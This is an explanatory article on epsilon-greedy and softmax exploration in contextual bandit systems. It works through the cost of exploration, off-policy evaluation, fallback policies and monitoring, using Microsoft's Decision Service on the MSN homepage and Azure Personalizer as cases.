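# Epsilon-greedy and softmax exploration in deployed systems: trading reward against fallback to a known policy

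## How a system mixes a known policy with exploration

Epsilon-greedy and softmax are rules for choosing actions in a system that learns from the results of its own decisions. Under both rules, the system sometimes takes an action other than the one it currently rates highest, because otherwise it might never learn about the alternatives. Companies use such rules to choose headlines, advertisements and prices. The problem of when to try alternatives first came up in the design of medical trials, where researchers want to collect useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

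Epsilon-greedy and softmax each have a single number that sets how much reward the operator risks for how much information. The system usually also has a "default" policy, which it follows when it is not exploring or returns to when something breaks. The term is confusing because it can mean either a policy that people have run and trusted for years or whatever the learning algorithm produced in its latest update.

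The formal setting is the *contextual bandit*. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016), a paper on Microsoft's Decision Service, explains it with a news website. When a visitor opens the site, it has a little information about her, such as her location and what she has read before. This is the *context*, x. The site picks one story for the top slot from the set A of stories available at that moment, and this is the *action*, a. It then records a *reward*, r, of 1 if she clicks and 0 if she doesn't. A *policy*, π, is any rule that maps contexts to actions, such as showing politics to adults and sports to teenagers. The operator wants the policy with the highest average reward.

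This is harder than ordinary machine learning because the site can record the reward only for the story it showed. If a program labels a photo "cat" and the correct label is "dog", we also know whether any other guess would have been right. But when a visitor ignores a politics story, we don't know whether she would have clicked on a sports story.

### What goes wrong without exploration

The simplest way to run such a system is the greedy algorithm, which averages the past rewards for each action and always takes the action with the highest average. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) repeats the classic example of how it fails. A system shows each of two headlines once, and by chance only the worse one gets a click. The better headline now has an average of 0. The worse headline's average will fall over time but can never reach 0, so the system never shows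 the better headline again.

Locking onto the worse headline is common at realistic click rates. Suppose 5 percent of visitors would click on the better headline and 3 percent on the worse. Most likely, neither gets a click on its first showing. The system then chooses between them at random until one gets a click, which gives that headline a positive average while the other's stays at 0. The worse headline gets that first click three times in eight. Across all possible outcomes of the first showings, the system permanently locks onto the worse headline about 37 percent of the time.

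The standard measure of the damage is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Over T decisions it is

R(T) = μ*·T − Σ μ(a_t),

where μ(a) is the mean reward of action a, a_t is the action taken at decision t, and μ* is the mean reward of the best action. With contexts, the comparison is with the best action in each context. The locked-in site loses 0.02 clicks per visitor, or 20,000 per million visitors, and the loss grows in a straight line for as long as the site runs. An algorithm that learns properly has regret that grows more slowly than that, so its average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

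In a real system the loop can run through several components. In an advertising example from Langford's *Learning to Interact* (2013), the system strongly recommends an ad, so the ad gets a prominent place and people click on it, which leads the system to recommend it even more strongly. According to *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, a post on Langford's blog, online learning systems that ignore the biasing effect of their own decisions "fail near-universally", since they may get very good at predicting what the site already shows and users already click on.

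A greedy system, which never explores deliberately, can get stuck on an inferior action, but it doesn't always. Slivkins and colleagues trace this lock-in to a *decoy*, a wrong picture of the rewards that makes an inferior action look best but correctly predicts that action's rewards. A greedy system that has settled on this picture keeps taking the action because the rewards match the prediction. They prove that the greedy algorithm gets stuck with some positive probability, possibly a very small one, if a decoy exists, and that it succeeds if none exists, as would almost any sensible algorithm. In contextual problems, the greedy system can succeed or fail. If visitors are varied enough, it ends up trying different actions on different people without deliberate exploration, and large experiments have given mixed results on whether deliberate exploration is worth adding. A site that never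 explores deliberately may therefore be doing well, but its own log can look much the same if it isn't.

Collecting more data under the old policy doesn't solve this, because that policy decided who received what. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the problem with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78 percent of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83 percent of another 350. But doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who do better anyway. Open surgery had the higher success rate both for small stones (93 percent versus 87) and for large stones (73 percent versus 69).

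The same reversal appeared in three hours of ad data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. People clicked on the second ad more often when the system rated the ad above it as likely to draw clicks (7.5 percent against 6.2). But when Bottou and colleagues split the pages by the system's rating of the second ad, the relation reversed in both halves. They suspect that searches by people who want to buy something raise both ads' ratings and the click rate, and they add that some further variable could reverse the result again. Choosing at random removes the problem, even for variables nobody has considered, because a random choice is independent of all of them.

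### Epsilon-greedy and its price

Agarwal and colleagues define epsilon-greedy as choosing an action uniformly at random with probability ε0 and otherwise following a default policy π0. According to *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, 2025), modern recommendation systems typically explore uniformly because this is simple and fits easily around an existing machine-learning model.

Suppose the default policy names one action in each context. The system can arrive at that action by two routes: it follows the default, with probability 1 − ε0, or it explores and the random draw happens to land there, with probability ε0/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. It can reach any other action only through the random draw. So:

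- the default action has probability 1 − ε0 + ε0/|A|
- each other action has probability ε0/|A|

The documentation of Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source learning library inside the Decision Service, gives the same two expressions. The smaller one is the *probability floor*, p_min, which is the lowest probability any available action can have.

The *propensity* is the probability with which the system chose the action it took. The system has to record it at the moment of choice, together with the context and the action, and add the reward later. With four topics and ε0 at 5 percent, the propensity of the default action is 0.95 + 0.0125 = 0.9625. The system should log this total whether the default or the random draw produced the action, not 0.95 for one route and 0.0125 for the other. An analyst can then reuse the log to estimate how some other policy would have done, by weighting each reward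 by the inverse of its propensity.

Exploration also has a price, and for epsilon-greedy it takes only a few lines to work out. Write V(π) for the average reward per decision under policy π, and μ(x, a) for the mean reward of action a in context x. In context x, epsilon-greedy takes action a with probability (1 − ε0)·π0(a|x) + ε0/|A|. Multiply this by μ(x, a), sum over the actions, and average over the contexts that arrive. The two parts separate:

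V = (1 − ε0)·V(π0) + ε0·V(uniform)

Here V(uniform) is the average reward from choosing at random every time. Subtracting both sides from V(π0) gives the loss per decision:

loss = ε0·[V(π0) − V(uniform)]

In this example, a site has four topics. The default policy gets a click rate of 0.10, and random choice would get 0.06. The gap is 0.04, and the two exploration rates below lead to quite different losses in clicks.

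| | ε0 = 5% | ε0 = 33% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the default action | 0.9625 | 0.7525 |
| Probability of each other action | 0.0125 | 0.0825 |
| Click rate of the mixture | 0.098 | 0.0868 |
| Loss per decision | 0.002 | 0.0132 |
| Clicks lost per million visitors | 2,000 | 13,200 |

The gap in this formula is between the default and the *average* available action, so an operator can reduce the loss from exploration without changing ε0 by removing clearly bad actions. If the default is worse than a random choice, the loss is negative and exploration raises expected reward immediately. The formula describes only averages. Any single visitor can still get the worst action, with probability ε0/|A|, which matters little for headlines but a great deal for drug doses. The formula also doesn't guarantee that total reward will stay above some level at every moment, which requires a different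 kind of algorithm.

It also assumes that today's action has no effect on tomorrow's context. That is roughly true of headlines. It is false of a machine where a wrong setting now leaves a worse situation an hour later. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes down the same mixture for problems of that sort and bounds the total loss from exploring by

ε·R_max / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + εγ)],

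where R_max is the largest reward available in one step and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each step relative to the step before. With γ = 0 only the present counts and the bound is ε·R_max, in line with the simple formula. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 it comes to about 84 times R_max, when the most that any policy could earn is 100 times R_max. This is a worst case, in which one random step throws away everything that would have followed it, and most real systems are presumably far more forgiving. Still, "we only explore 5 percent of the time" is a much weaker reassurance when decisions build on one another.

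If ε0 never changes, the system keeps losing reward to exploration at the same rate, even after it has nothing left to learn. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) therefore analyses a version where the exploration rate falls roughly as t^(−1/3) with the number of decisions t, which keeps regret on the order of t^(2/3). Algorithms that adapt their exploration to the rewards they have seen can reduce regret to around the square root of t. But these results assume that the average reward of each option stays fixed. The textbook acknowledges that real applications are nearly stable only for stretches of time, and on a news site, where both the stories and the readers' interests change, there is a decent case for continuing to explore despite the lost reward.

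The more serious complaint about epsilon-greedy is that it explores inefficiently, giving a promising runner-up and an obviously bad action the same probability. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) quantifies this inefficiency for a case with 20 possible actions, ε0 = 0.1, and a candidate policy that agrees with the logging policy half the time and otherwise acts at random. For evaluating that candidate, a log of n decisions has an effective sample size of only about 0.01n, because each non-default action has a propensity of 0.005 and half of the candidate's choices must therefore be evaluated on a very small share of the data.

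### Softmax: exploring by score

Softmax tries to spend the exploration where it might pay. It needs a model that gives each action a score in each context, s(x, a), usually a prediction of the reward. It then chooses with probability

p(a|x) = exp(λ·s(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(λ·s(x, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b on the menu. At λ = 0 the scores drop out and every action is equally likely. As λ grows without limit, the top-scoring action takes all the probability and exploration stops. In between, an action with a higher score always gets a higher probability.

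Softmax exploration goes back to Luce's 1959 axiom of choice, according to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), and its notation varies. That paper divides the scores by a "temperature" τ, which is 1/λ, so τ = 0 means no exploration. Slivkins's textbook multiplies the scores by its own τ, so τ = 0 means choosing entirely at random. Anyone copying a setting between systems should check which convention it follows.

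Sources also disagree about whether softmax exploration accounts for uncertainty. Vowpal Wabbit's *Contextual Bandit algorithms* recommends using λ to control exploration "based on the uncertainty in the learned policy". *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017), which uses another name for softmax, says the method's crucial shortcoming is that it does not reason about uncertainty. This criticism is correct for ordinary softmax, which responds to how close the actions' scores are. An action with an average reward of 0.08 after ten trials gets the same probability as one with an average of 0.08 after ten thousand, though the system has far more to learn about the first. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) describes the fix as adding more noise to the scores of actions with fewer trials.

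Unlike epsilon-greedy, softmax has no separate default policy to fall back on. Its implicit default is the model's top-scoring action, and the model's scores determine the whole distribution. If the scores are wrong, both the preferred action and the exploration around it go wrong. An operator can guarantee every action a minimum probability by mixing a small uniform share into the softmax distribution (Vowpal Wabbit has a function for this), but that doesn't add a trusted policy to the mixture.

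### Three things people call a safe default

The formula for the reward that epsilon-greedy gives up holds for any π0, but how reassuring it is depends on which policy the operator chooses. The sources allow choices that offer very different kinds of protection. Agarwal and colleagues let π0 be either the production baseline or the current best guess at an optimal policy. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes a default policy as usually "known to be fairly good", and says it may be already deployed, newly trained, or both.

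**The existing policy as the default.** Here π0 is the policy that ran before learning began, such as the editors' ordering of stories or a set of hand-written rules. Epsilon-greedy suits this setup because it needs only an action from the default. The support-bot paper otherwise advises against the method but accepts that it can work with an existing rule-based system. The learner trains on the log and does not affect what visitors see, so the site in the example above gets 0.098 clicks per visitor however good or bad the learner is. This is the only arrangement in which the identity contains a term that someone has reason to trust, because the operator knows V(π0) = 0.10 from experience. It protects the site against a bad learner, but to benefit from a good one, the operator has to promote the learned policy at some point.

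By default, Vowpal Wabbit follows the current learned policy with probability 1 − ε, where ε is 0.05, and otherwise draws an action at random. This protects against lock-in, because the random draws keep producing evidence about actions the learned policy would not choose. It gives almost no protection in the short run if the learned policy itself is bad. Suppose a bug leaves that policy with a click rate of 0.04, while random draws have a click rate of 0.06. With ε at 0.05, the site gets 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.041, less than half of what the incumbent would have earned, and reducing exploration would make this slightly worse. In one real case, the Decision Service's first experiment on the MSN homepage performed poorly, which Agarwal and colleagues traced to low click rates combined with a reward coded as −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1.

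The incumbent policy can also be kept outside the mixture, as a reserve, while the learned policy makes the ordinary decisions. The Decision Service supports this by estimating in real time how the deployed policy compares with a "safe" one, so that a control loop can switch policies when the deployed one does worse. Operators can also put fixed rules after the learner that limit or reverse its choices. The reserve protects only against failures that a person or monitor notices, and it doesn't prevent losses before the switch. If the buggy policy above runs for 100,000 visitors before the switch, the site gets 5,900 fewer clicks than it would have under the incumbent. Estimating how the reserve policy would perform also requires logged decisions that match what it would have chosen. Where the two policies disagree, those decisions come only from exploration, so if ε0 is zero, the monitor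 has no data for comparing them there.

Much of the risk arises when a system switches from one of these arrangements to another. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) proposes an explicit test for when to switch. Its algorithm starts with the production policy making every decision and trains a new policy on the log. After each decision, it computes a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's reward and an optimistic estimate of the deployed policy's, and it switches only when the pessimistic estimate is at least as high as the optimistic one. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the chance of deploying a worse policy at any given time is at most 10 percent, which is a useful guarantee but a looser one than the word "safe" suggests. The guarantee also depends on the propensities in the log, so a production policy that always makes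 the same choice in the same context would provide very little evidence for the test. After the first switch, the algorithm compares new policies with the newly deployed one, so an early mistake lowers the standard that later policies must meet.

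## MSN's news homepage: exploring at a rate of 33 percent

In September 2015 Microsoft began testing a learning system called the Decision Service on the homepage of MSN, its news site. Until then editors had ordered the stories, and their ordering had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. According to Microsoft's timeline of the project, the new system was handling 100 percent of the traffic by January 2016. Agarwal and colleagues described the system in a June 2016 paper, which they heavily rewrote in 2017. In the 2017 version, they report that it was rolled out to all logged-in users.

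Editors still selected the stories that could appear, typically tens of them, and the Decision Service chose among those. It had each visitor's location and, for logged-in visitors, details such as age and the topics of stories they had previously clicked. It learned from clicks on the most prominent slot in a segment of the page, and MSN used the resulting policy to fill the other slots too.

The service used epsilon-greedy exploration with ε0 at 33 percent, so about one decision in three was a random draw from the editors' selection. The rest followed the default policy π0, which here was the latest learned policy. The editors' ordering was the incumbent policy, but it was not part of the mixture.

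MSN's exploration rate of 33 percent was high compared with Vowpal Wabbit's default of 5 percent. Exploring this much was less risky at MSN than it would be in most places, because an editor had approved every story the system could choose and a bad choice lost at most a click. Agarwal and colleagues explain their settings by the amount of data and how quickly news changes.

### From a click to a new model

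The Decision Service repeats four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. Suppose a visitor opens the homepage at 9:00. Software on MSN's servers calculates a probability for each story, draws one, and sends the context, the story and its probability to a logging component under a unique key. If she clicks, her browser reports the click under the same key. The logging component waits ten minutes and then joins the two records. If no click has arrived by then, it enters the reward for "no click". The learner updates its model with the joined record, and the servers receive a new model every five minutes. A click at 9:01 can therefore start to affect other visitors after 9:10, probably by about 9:15.

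Until a first model exists, the servers can use a default policy that the application provides. For a news site with editors, the obvious choice is the editors' ordering. This is the only stage in the loop when the site could use that ordering for its non-exploratory decisions.

The ten-minute wait is deliberate, since the loop took about seven seconds from a click to a new model when the adjustable delays were removed. Some stories attract clicks faster than others, and a learner that trains on each click as it arrives will temporarily overrate the faster stories. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this by moving the clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the rest. The resulting policy looked 1.3 times as good in training as it did on later test data, and 1.7 times as good when the learner gave new data a constant weight. Waiting the same time for every story removes this bias but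 slows the response to breaking news.

The random draws are also repeatable, because the software seeds its random number generator with each decision's key and records which model it used. An engineer can then rerun a day offline and see where the results differ from what happened. This helped the team trace one badly performing MSN model to a bug in the learning library, which had reset the allowed range of predictions to one that didn't fit the actual rewards.

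### Evaluating a policy that never ran

Weighting logged rewards by the inverse of their propensities, to estimate how another policy would have done, is called *inverse propensity scoring*, or IPS. For a log of N decisions, with context x_t, action a_t, reward r_t and propensity p_t at decision t,

ips(π) = (1/N) · Σ 1{π(x_t) = a_t} · r_t / p_t.

The term 1{…} is 1 when the policy π would have made the logged choice and 0 otherwise, so the analyst discards the decisions that π would have made differently.

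With 20 articles and ε0 at 33 percent, the probability floor p_min is 0.33/20 = 0.0165. Suppose the learned policy never picks a certain article, but 4 percent of visitors would click on it. Out of a million visitors, about 16,500 see it through the random draw, and 660 of them click. Each click is weighted by 1/0.0165, or about 61, which brings the total to 40,000. Dividing by the million visitors gives 4 percent, the article's true click rate.

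The average is right, but a single estimate can be far off. With only 10,000 visitors, about 165 see the article and six or seven click. One click more or less then moves the estimate by 0.6 percentage points. In the 2016 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues give a confidence interval for rewards between 0 and 1, whose width is

sqrt( (C / (p_min·N)) · log(K/δ) ).

Here K is the number of policies that the analyst evaluates from the same log, δ is the allowed chance that any of the K intervals misses the true value, and C is a small constant. The formula requires N to be larger than 1/p_min, a condition that a busy site easily meets.

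Since p_min and N appear only as a product, halving the exploration rate doubles the data needed for the same precision. The second column below shows the figures MSN would have had at Vowpal Wabbit's exploration rate of 5 percent.

| With 20 articles | ε0 = 33% | ε0 = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability floor p_min | 0.0165 | 0.0025 |
| Largest weight on a click | 61 | 400 |
| Data needed for the same width | 1 | 6.6 times as much |

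The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with K, the number of policies. At 95 percent confidence, evaluating a billion policies takes only about eight times as much data as evaluating one. This is the basis for the slogan on Microsoft Research's *Multiworld Testing* page, "Exponentially better than A/B testing". An *A/B test* runs each policy live on its own random share of visitors, so with K policies, each gets 1/K of the data.

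The slogan is true about growth in K, but ignoring constants, the log gives a narrower guaranteed interval than an A/B test only when the number of policies, K, is larger than 1/p_min. That threshold is 61 policies at MSN's exploration rate and 400 at 5 percent. An A/B test is more precise for comparing two particular policies, provided the experimenter is willing to show both to real visitors. The log is better for searching through thousands of candidates, or for evaluating one that nobody had thought of when the data was collected.

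The weight of 61 is also a worst case. If a candidate agrees with the learned policy on 90 percent of visits, most of its matching clicks have a weight of about 1.5, and the average over all visits is about 7. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from medicine. A trial assigns a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most patients and 1/1000 to a small high-risk group. An interval based on the largest weight has to allow for a weight of 1,000 for every patient, although nearly all the weights are 5. The paper therefore bases its intervals on the variation observed in the data.

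IPS has not replaced live tests since then. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, three researchers at the advertising company Criteo, write in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) that such estimates generally cannot do so, because they become unreliable when the new system differs much from the old one. They instead use propensities to make the A/B test more precise. Their motivating case is a test of two identical systems, where the ordinary comparison of averages is still noisy but a comparison weighted by propensity gives a difference of exactly zero. Their estimator gains precision when the two systems behave alike and reduces to the ordinary comparison when they have nothing in common.

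### What the live tests measured

MSN also relied on A/B tests for its launch decision, comparing the Decision Service with the editors' ordering. On a segment of the page called the Slate, the service raised the click rate by more than 25 percent over two weeks, with daily gains between 18 and 55 percent. The gain was 5.3 percent on another segment, the Panel, which has ten times the traffic. If Panel visitors click about as often, that smaller percentage meant roughly twice as many extra clicks. Sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved, which is some evidence that the service wasn't just promoting clickbait. In a 2017 post on Microsoft Research's blog, Agarwal and Langford reported a 26 percent gain from the January 2016 deployment.

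The design of the test implies that these gains are net of exploration, though Agarwal and colleagues never say so. The test compared the whole service with the editors, so the service's click rate included visitors who got a random story. The 25 percent therefore already accounts for any clicks lost to exploration.

It follows that the learned policy alone was better than the headline figure. By the value formula for epsilon-greedy, with the editors' click rate set to 1 and assuming that the test ran at the 33 percent rate,

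1.25 = 0.67 · L + 0.33 · U,

where L is the click rate of the learned policy and U that of a random choice. If random stories did as well as the editors' ordering (U = 1), then L is 1.37. If they did only 80 percent as well, L is 1.47.

The one separate estimate of L comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who replayed a full day of MSN data from April 2016 and used IPS to track the learned policy against the editors'. By the end of the day, the learned policy was 42 percent ahead. This is a one-day replay estimate of a policy with no exploration, so it shouldn't be read as a second, better test result alongside the 25 percent from the same paper. Putting L = 1.42 into the equation gives U of about 0.9. The two figures come from different months, so this is only a rough consistency check, but it fits the idea that a random pick from stories the editors had already approved isn't much worse than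 their own ordering.

By these numbers, exploration reduced MSN's improvement over the editors by about 17 points. At ε0 = 5 percent the reduction would have been under 3 points, and the service would have beaten the editors by 39 percent instead of 25, if the learned policy had stayed equally good. That assumption is very uncertain, but there is some reason to think the policy would have stayed nearly as good. In the replay, it overtook the editors after 65,000 decisions, about a minute's traffic at 1,000 requests a second. If exploring at 5 percent had required 6.6 times as much data, this would have taken about seven minutes. However, learning what suits a small group of readers takes far more data than beating the editors on average, and stories may not stay on the page long enough for slow learning to help. On balance, 33 percent was probably higher than MSN needed, though nobody seems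 to have published the experiment that would settle it.

In 2016 the authors expected better exploration to raise clicks further, and *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, Langford's post announcing the system, mentions more advanced methods than epsilon-greedy. Another customer, the media site Complex, started with epsilon-greedy. The team then replayed its log and found higher click rates when combining a method that trains several models and explores where they disagree with changes to the learning rate and features.

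The MSN test doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploration, because the service also personalised the page and updated its policy every few minutes. In a third deployment, at the advertising company TrackRevenue, the Decision Service earned 18 percent more revenue than the existing epsilon-greedy system, which ignored context. The two systems were otherwise similar, so Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gain to the use of context, which the MSN test couldn't separate from exploration.

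Some existing policies make exploration unnecessary at first. Microsoft's cloud division used to wait ten minutes for an unresponsive machine before giving up on it. Its records show when each machine came back, if it did, and therefore what would have happened with any shorter wait. The team estimated from those records alone that a learned policy would cut wasted time by 19 percent. But once a learned policy starts giving up earlier, the records no longer include what happens after that point, and the system has to explore to collect that data again. At MSN, the editors' ordering never showed what would have happened with a different ordering.

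### A policy two days old

Lowering the exploration rate over time would have made little sense at MSN, because what the system learned soon went out of date. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of data and tested it, without updates, on the next two days. On the second day its click rate was 73 percent of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day it was 46 percent.

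The comparison somewhat favors the fresh policies because each was trained on data from the day it was tested on, while a live system can learn only from the hours of that day that have already passed. Still, the click rate fell by half in two days, which explains why the team kept ε0 fixed and reset the learning rate every day. Without the reset, most online learning algorithms would gradually give less weight to new data.

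These figures also matter for fallback, because the natural response to a failure is to go back to the last model that worked. Suppose a fresh policy beats the editors by 42 percent, as in the replay. A day-old policy would then perform at 0.73 × 1.42 = 1.04 times the editors' level, about even with them, and a two-day-old one at 0.65 times, well below them. The editors' ordering doesn't decay like this because they redo it as the news changes.

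An incumbent policy that relies on daily human work, as MSN's relied on editors, is a fallback only while people still do that work. In 2020 Microsoft cut jobs at MSN, and a former employee told Government Technology that the cuts dramatically reduced the number of people curating the site. Nothing in that account connects the cuts to the Decision Service.

### When an editor overrides the learner

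MSN's editors could lock a story into place, typically for breaking news, and other business rules could also change the page after the learner had chosen. These overrides are a safeguard, but they can also corrupt the log, because many systems record what finally appeared on the page. If the learner picked story A with probability p and an editor replaced it with story B, such a log pairs B and its clicks with p, the probability of picking A.

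Suppose editors override 10 percent of decisions, always in favour of B, and an analyst uses the log to evaluate the policy "always show B". The other 90 percent of decisions are sound and contribute 0.9 times B's true click rate. Each overridden decision counts as a match for the policy and gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability of the story the learner originally picked. Each story on the menu contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the average weight, so with 20 stories the average is 20. The overrides therefore add 0.1 × 20 = 2 times B's click rate, and the estimate is 2.9 times the true rate.

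Raising the exploration rate doesn't correct the estimate, because the rate has cancelled out, and with more data the estimate still converges to the wrong number.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect on MSN data. They overrode 10 percent of the actions in the training data without changing the recorded probabilities, then compared the performance estimated from the log with performance on clean test data. The two differed by a factor of 3.0, which is close to 2.9. The match is partly luck, since their policies were more complicated than "always show B". They also tried several other errors they had met in practice. On correct data, the discrepancy was always within 5 percent.

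| Error in the training data | Discrepancy between training and test |
| --- | --- |
| Overrides recorded with the wrong probability | 3.0-fold |
| The chosen action included among the features | 8.7-fold |
| Demographic features missing at decision time | 2.4-fold |
| Clicks on two popular articles arriving early | 1.3-fold |
| Browsing history altered in 20% of records | 1.2-fold |

The worst error in the table is easy to make. If someone stores the decision with the rest of the context, the learner trains on a feature that identifies the chosen story perfectly but doesn't exist yet when the system has to choose.

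The Decision Service avoids the override problem by logging each choice immediately, before any later rule can act. The record contains the chosen action, its probability, and the reward that followed. If an editor replaced the chosen action, the reward reflects the replacement. This is correct because the analyst is estimating the result of *choosing* that action on a site where editors sometimes intervene, which is the result the operator will get. The estimate stays valid as long as the editors' habits stay the same, but Agarwal and colleagues note that the business rules at MSN and Complex changed over time.

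Large advertising systems often can't log this way. In *Beyond IPS*, a paper from Meta, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which an ad has to pass through several ranking models, an auction, filters and business rules before anyone sees it. No single step makes a random choice with a known probability, so propensities are "typically neither logged nor well-defined". The researchers train a model to predict clicks, giving more weight to logged ads that resemble those the candidate policies would pick, and use it to score the ads each candidate would have shown. In tests on Meta's production traffic, the weighted model picked the better policies more reliably than an unweighted one. If a candidate would show too many ads unlike anything in the log, their rule sends it to a live A/B test. MSN's problem was easier because one component made the choice and could log its probability.

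### Which safeguards were running

The Decision Service used IPS to compare the learned policy with a "safe" one in real time and showed the results on a dashboard. To demonstrate this, Agarwal and colleagues fed MSN data through a live copy of the service and compared the learned policy with three simple ones, which always chose the editors' first, second and third story respectively. Each estimate was ready about ten seconds after the decisions it covered. In the 2016 version, they also checked the method against the A/B test. The IPS estimate came within 2.5 percent of the click rate in the control group, which had seen the editors' ordering.

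The authors write that the service could automatically roll back a policy that fell too far behind the previous best one, or raise an alarm when a policy started doing worse than a reasonable baseline. But in the 2017 version of the paper, more than a year after the launch, alarms based on these estimates were "not in production yet", although several customers planned to install them. More sophisticated safeguards were future work. MSN was using editorial locks and business rules, plus whatever steps its staff took after looking at the estimates.

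Suppose the editors' ordering would get clicks from 5 percent of visitors, a faulty learned policy gets 3 percent, and the two agree on 30 percent of visits. With 20 articles and ε0 at 33 percent, such an alarm could have gone off after about 21,000 decisions, when the gap reaches two standard errors. MSN has that many visitors in under half a minute, so most of the delay would come from the ten-minute wait for clicks. Complex, with 35,000 events a day, would need about 15 hours, or four days at an exploration rate of 5 percent. Exploration loses a small site clicks every day, but without it the site may not notice a failure until the week is nearly over.

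An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who checks a dashboard every few seconds, and acts the first time the interval favours one side, will be wrong much more often than 5 percent of the time. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) solves this with a series of intervals that, with 95 percent probability, *all* contain the true value, however long the operator keeps watching. The intervals come from an imagined gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a proposed value of the policy. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So the operator can rule out every value against which her wealth has reached 20 units.

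They use this for what they call *gated deployment*. As in the switching test of Jagerman and colleagues, the current policy makes all the decisions until the log shows that a new one is better. In an experiment built from images of handwritten digits, the new policy's average reward was about 0.17 higher, and it took 657 logged decisions to show that it was better. A live A/B test with the same kind of guarantee needed 440 decisions, but the new policy made half of them. If the new policy had been worse, it would still have made 220 decisions in the A/B test, but none under gated deployment.

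Their proof assumes that conditions are stable and that one fixed policy collects the data. Neither was true at MSN, where the policy changed every five minutes and the news changed all day. Waudby-Smith and colleagues, a group that includes all three of these authors, later removed both assumptions. Their method lets an operator keep monitoring the system while it learns and its audience changes. The system must still give a positive probability to every action that the new policy might take, so it must still explore. The Decision Service's planned rollback would have needed something like this method to act without a person in charge.

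### Keeping the learner away from the best slots

An operator can also limit the damage by keeping the learner out of the most valuable slots, where mistakes do the most harm, but this limits the gains as well. Agarwal and colleagues draw this lesson from their deployments in the 2016 version of their paper, though they left it out of the 2017 version.

By MSN's figures, and again assuming that clicks are proportional to traffic, the Panel gets 10 units of clicks a day under the editors for every 1 the Slate gets. On a normal day, the learner adds 0.25 units on the Slate and 0.53 on the Panel. A bad model that cut clicks by 30 percent for a day would lose 0.3 units on the Slate and 3 on the Panel. Making up that loss would take a little over one normal day on the Slate and almost six on the Panel.

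This makes the Slate the sensible place to start. But an operator who stays there for good gives up two thirds of the total gain. Under these assumptions, the learner is worth having on the Panel as long as fewer than about 15 percent of days are bad. A new deployment may well exceed that limit, and the service's first experiment at MSN did go badly. A system that has run for months without trouble should easily stay below it. The argument for shielding therefore applies mostly to the early period, but nothing forces anyone to revisit the decision later. A slot where the learner never acts produces no exploration data, so the operator can't use the log to estimate how much reward is lost by shielding it.

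An A/B test on a small share of visitors avoids this problem. If the learner controls the best slot for 1 percent of the audience, a bad day does a hundredth as much harm, and the operator still sees how the learner performs there. MSN ran test flights of this general kind before the full launch. Editorial locks are harder to replace because they cover moments such as breaking news, when an editor may have information that the learner lacks and even a small random share of wrong front pages could be embarrassing.

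## Azure Personalizer: learning behind the default before replacing it

Azure Personalizer, a cloud service that Microsoft offered to other companies, could train its model on the choices of the customer's existing system before letting it make any decisions. This was a more cautious start than at MSN, which gave its homepage to a learned policy after testing it against the editors. Taymanov explains in *Real World RL with Vowpal Wabbit and Azure Personalizer* that the service ran on Vowpal Wabbit, the library inside the Decision Service.

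An application used Personalizer through two calls. It first sent a *Rank* call with the context and the possible actions, and the service returned the action to show. The application later sent a *Reward* call with a number between 0 and 1. If no reward arrived within a set waiting time, the service logged a default value.

Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023, and its *Ending Support in 2026* lists the service's retirement date as 1 October 2026. Microsoft presumably shut it down that day, since its notice for another service with the same retirement date, *AI Services Anomaly Detector will be retired on 1 October 2026* (2023), ruled out any use after retirement. Microsoft recommended that Personalizer customers move to the open-source project microsoft/learning-loop. Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* defines a "learning loop" as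 one Personalizer resource, which a customer created for one part of an application. Customers who use the open-source code have to run that loop themselves and manage exploration and fallback.

### Exploration as a single percentage

Personalizer explored with epsilon-greedy. The customer set the exploration rate ε0 as a percentage of Rank calls, and the service used the learned policy as the default π0 for the rest. Microsoft called the setting "a business decision" and warned against choosing 0 or 100 percent. At 0 percent, the service would never try anything new, which Microsoft said leads to "model stagnation, drift, and ultimately lower performance". At 100 percent, every choice would be random, so nothing the model learned would affect what users saw.

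Setting exploration to 100 percent loses reward, but it produces an excellent log for comparing policies because every action has the same propensity. A company could sensibly do this on a small part of its traffic for a week. With exploration set to zero, the company may lose no reward in the short term, but its log will contain almost no information about how another policy would have performed.

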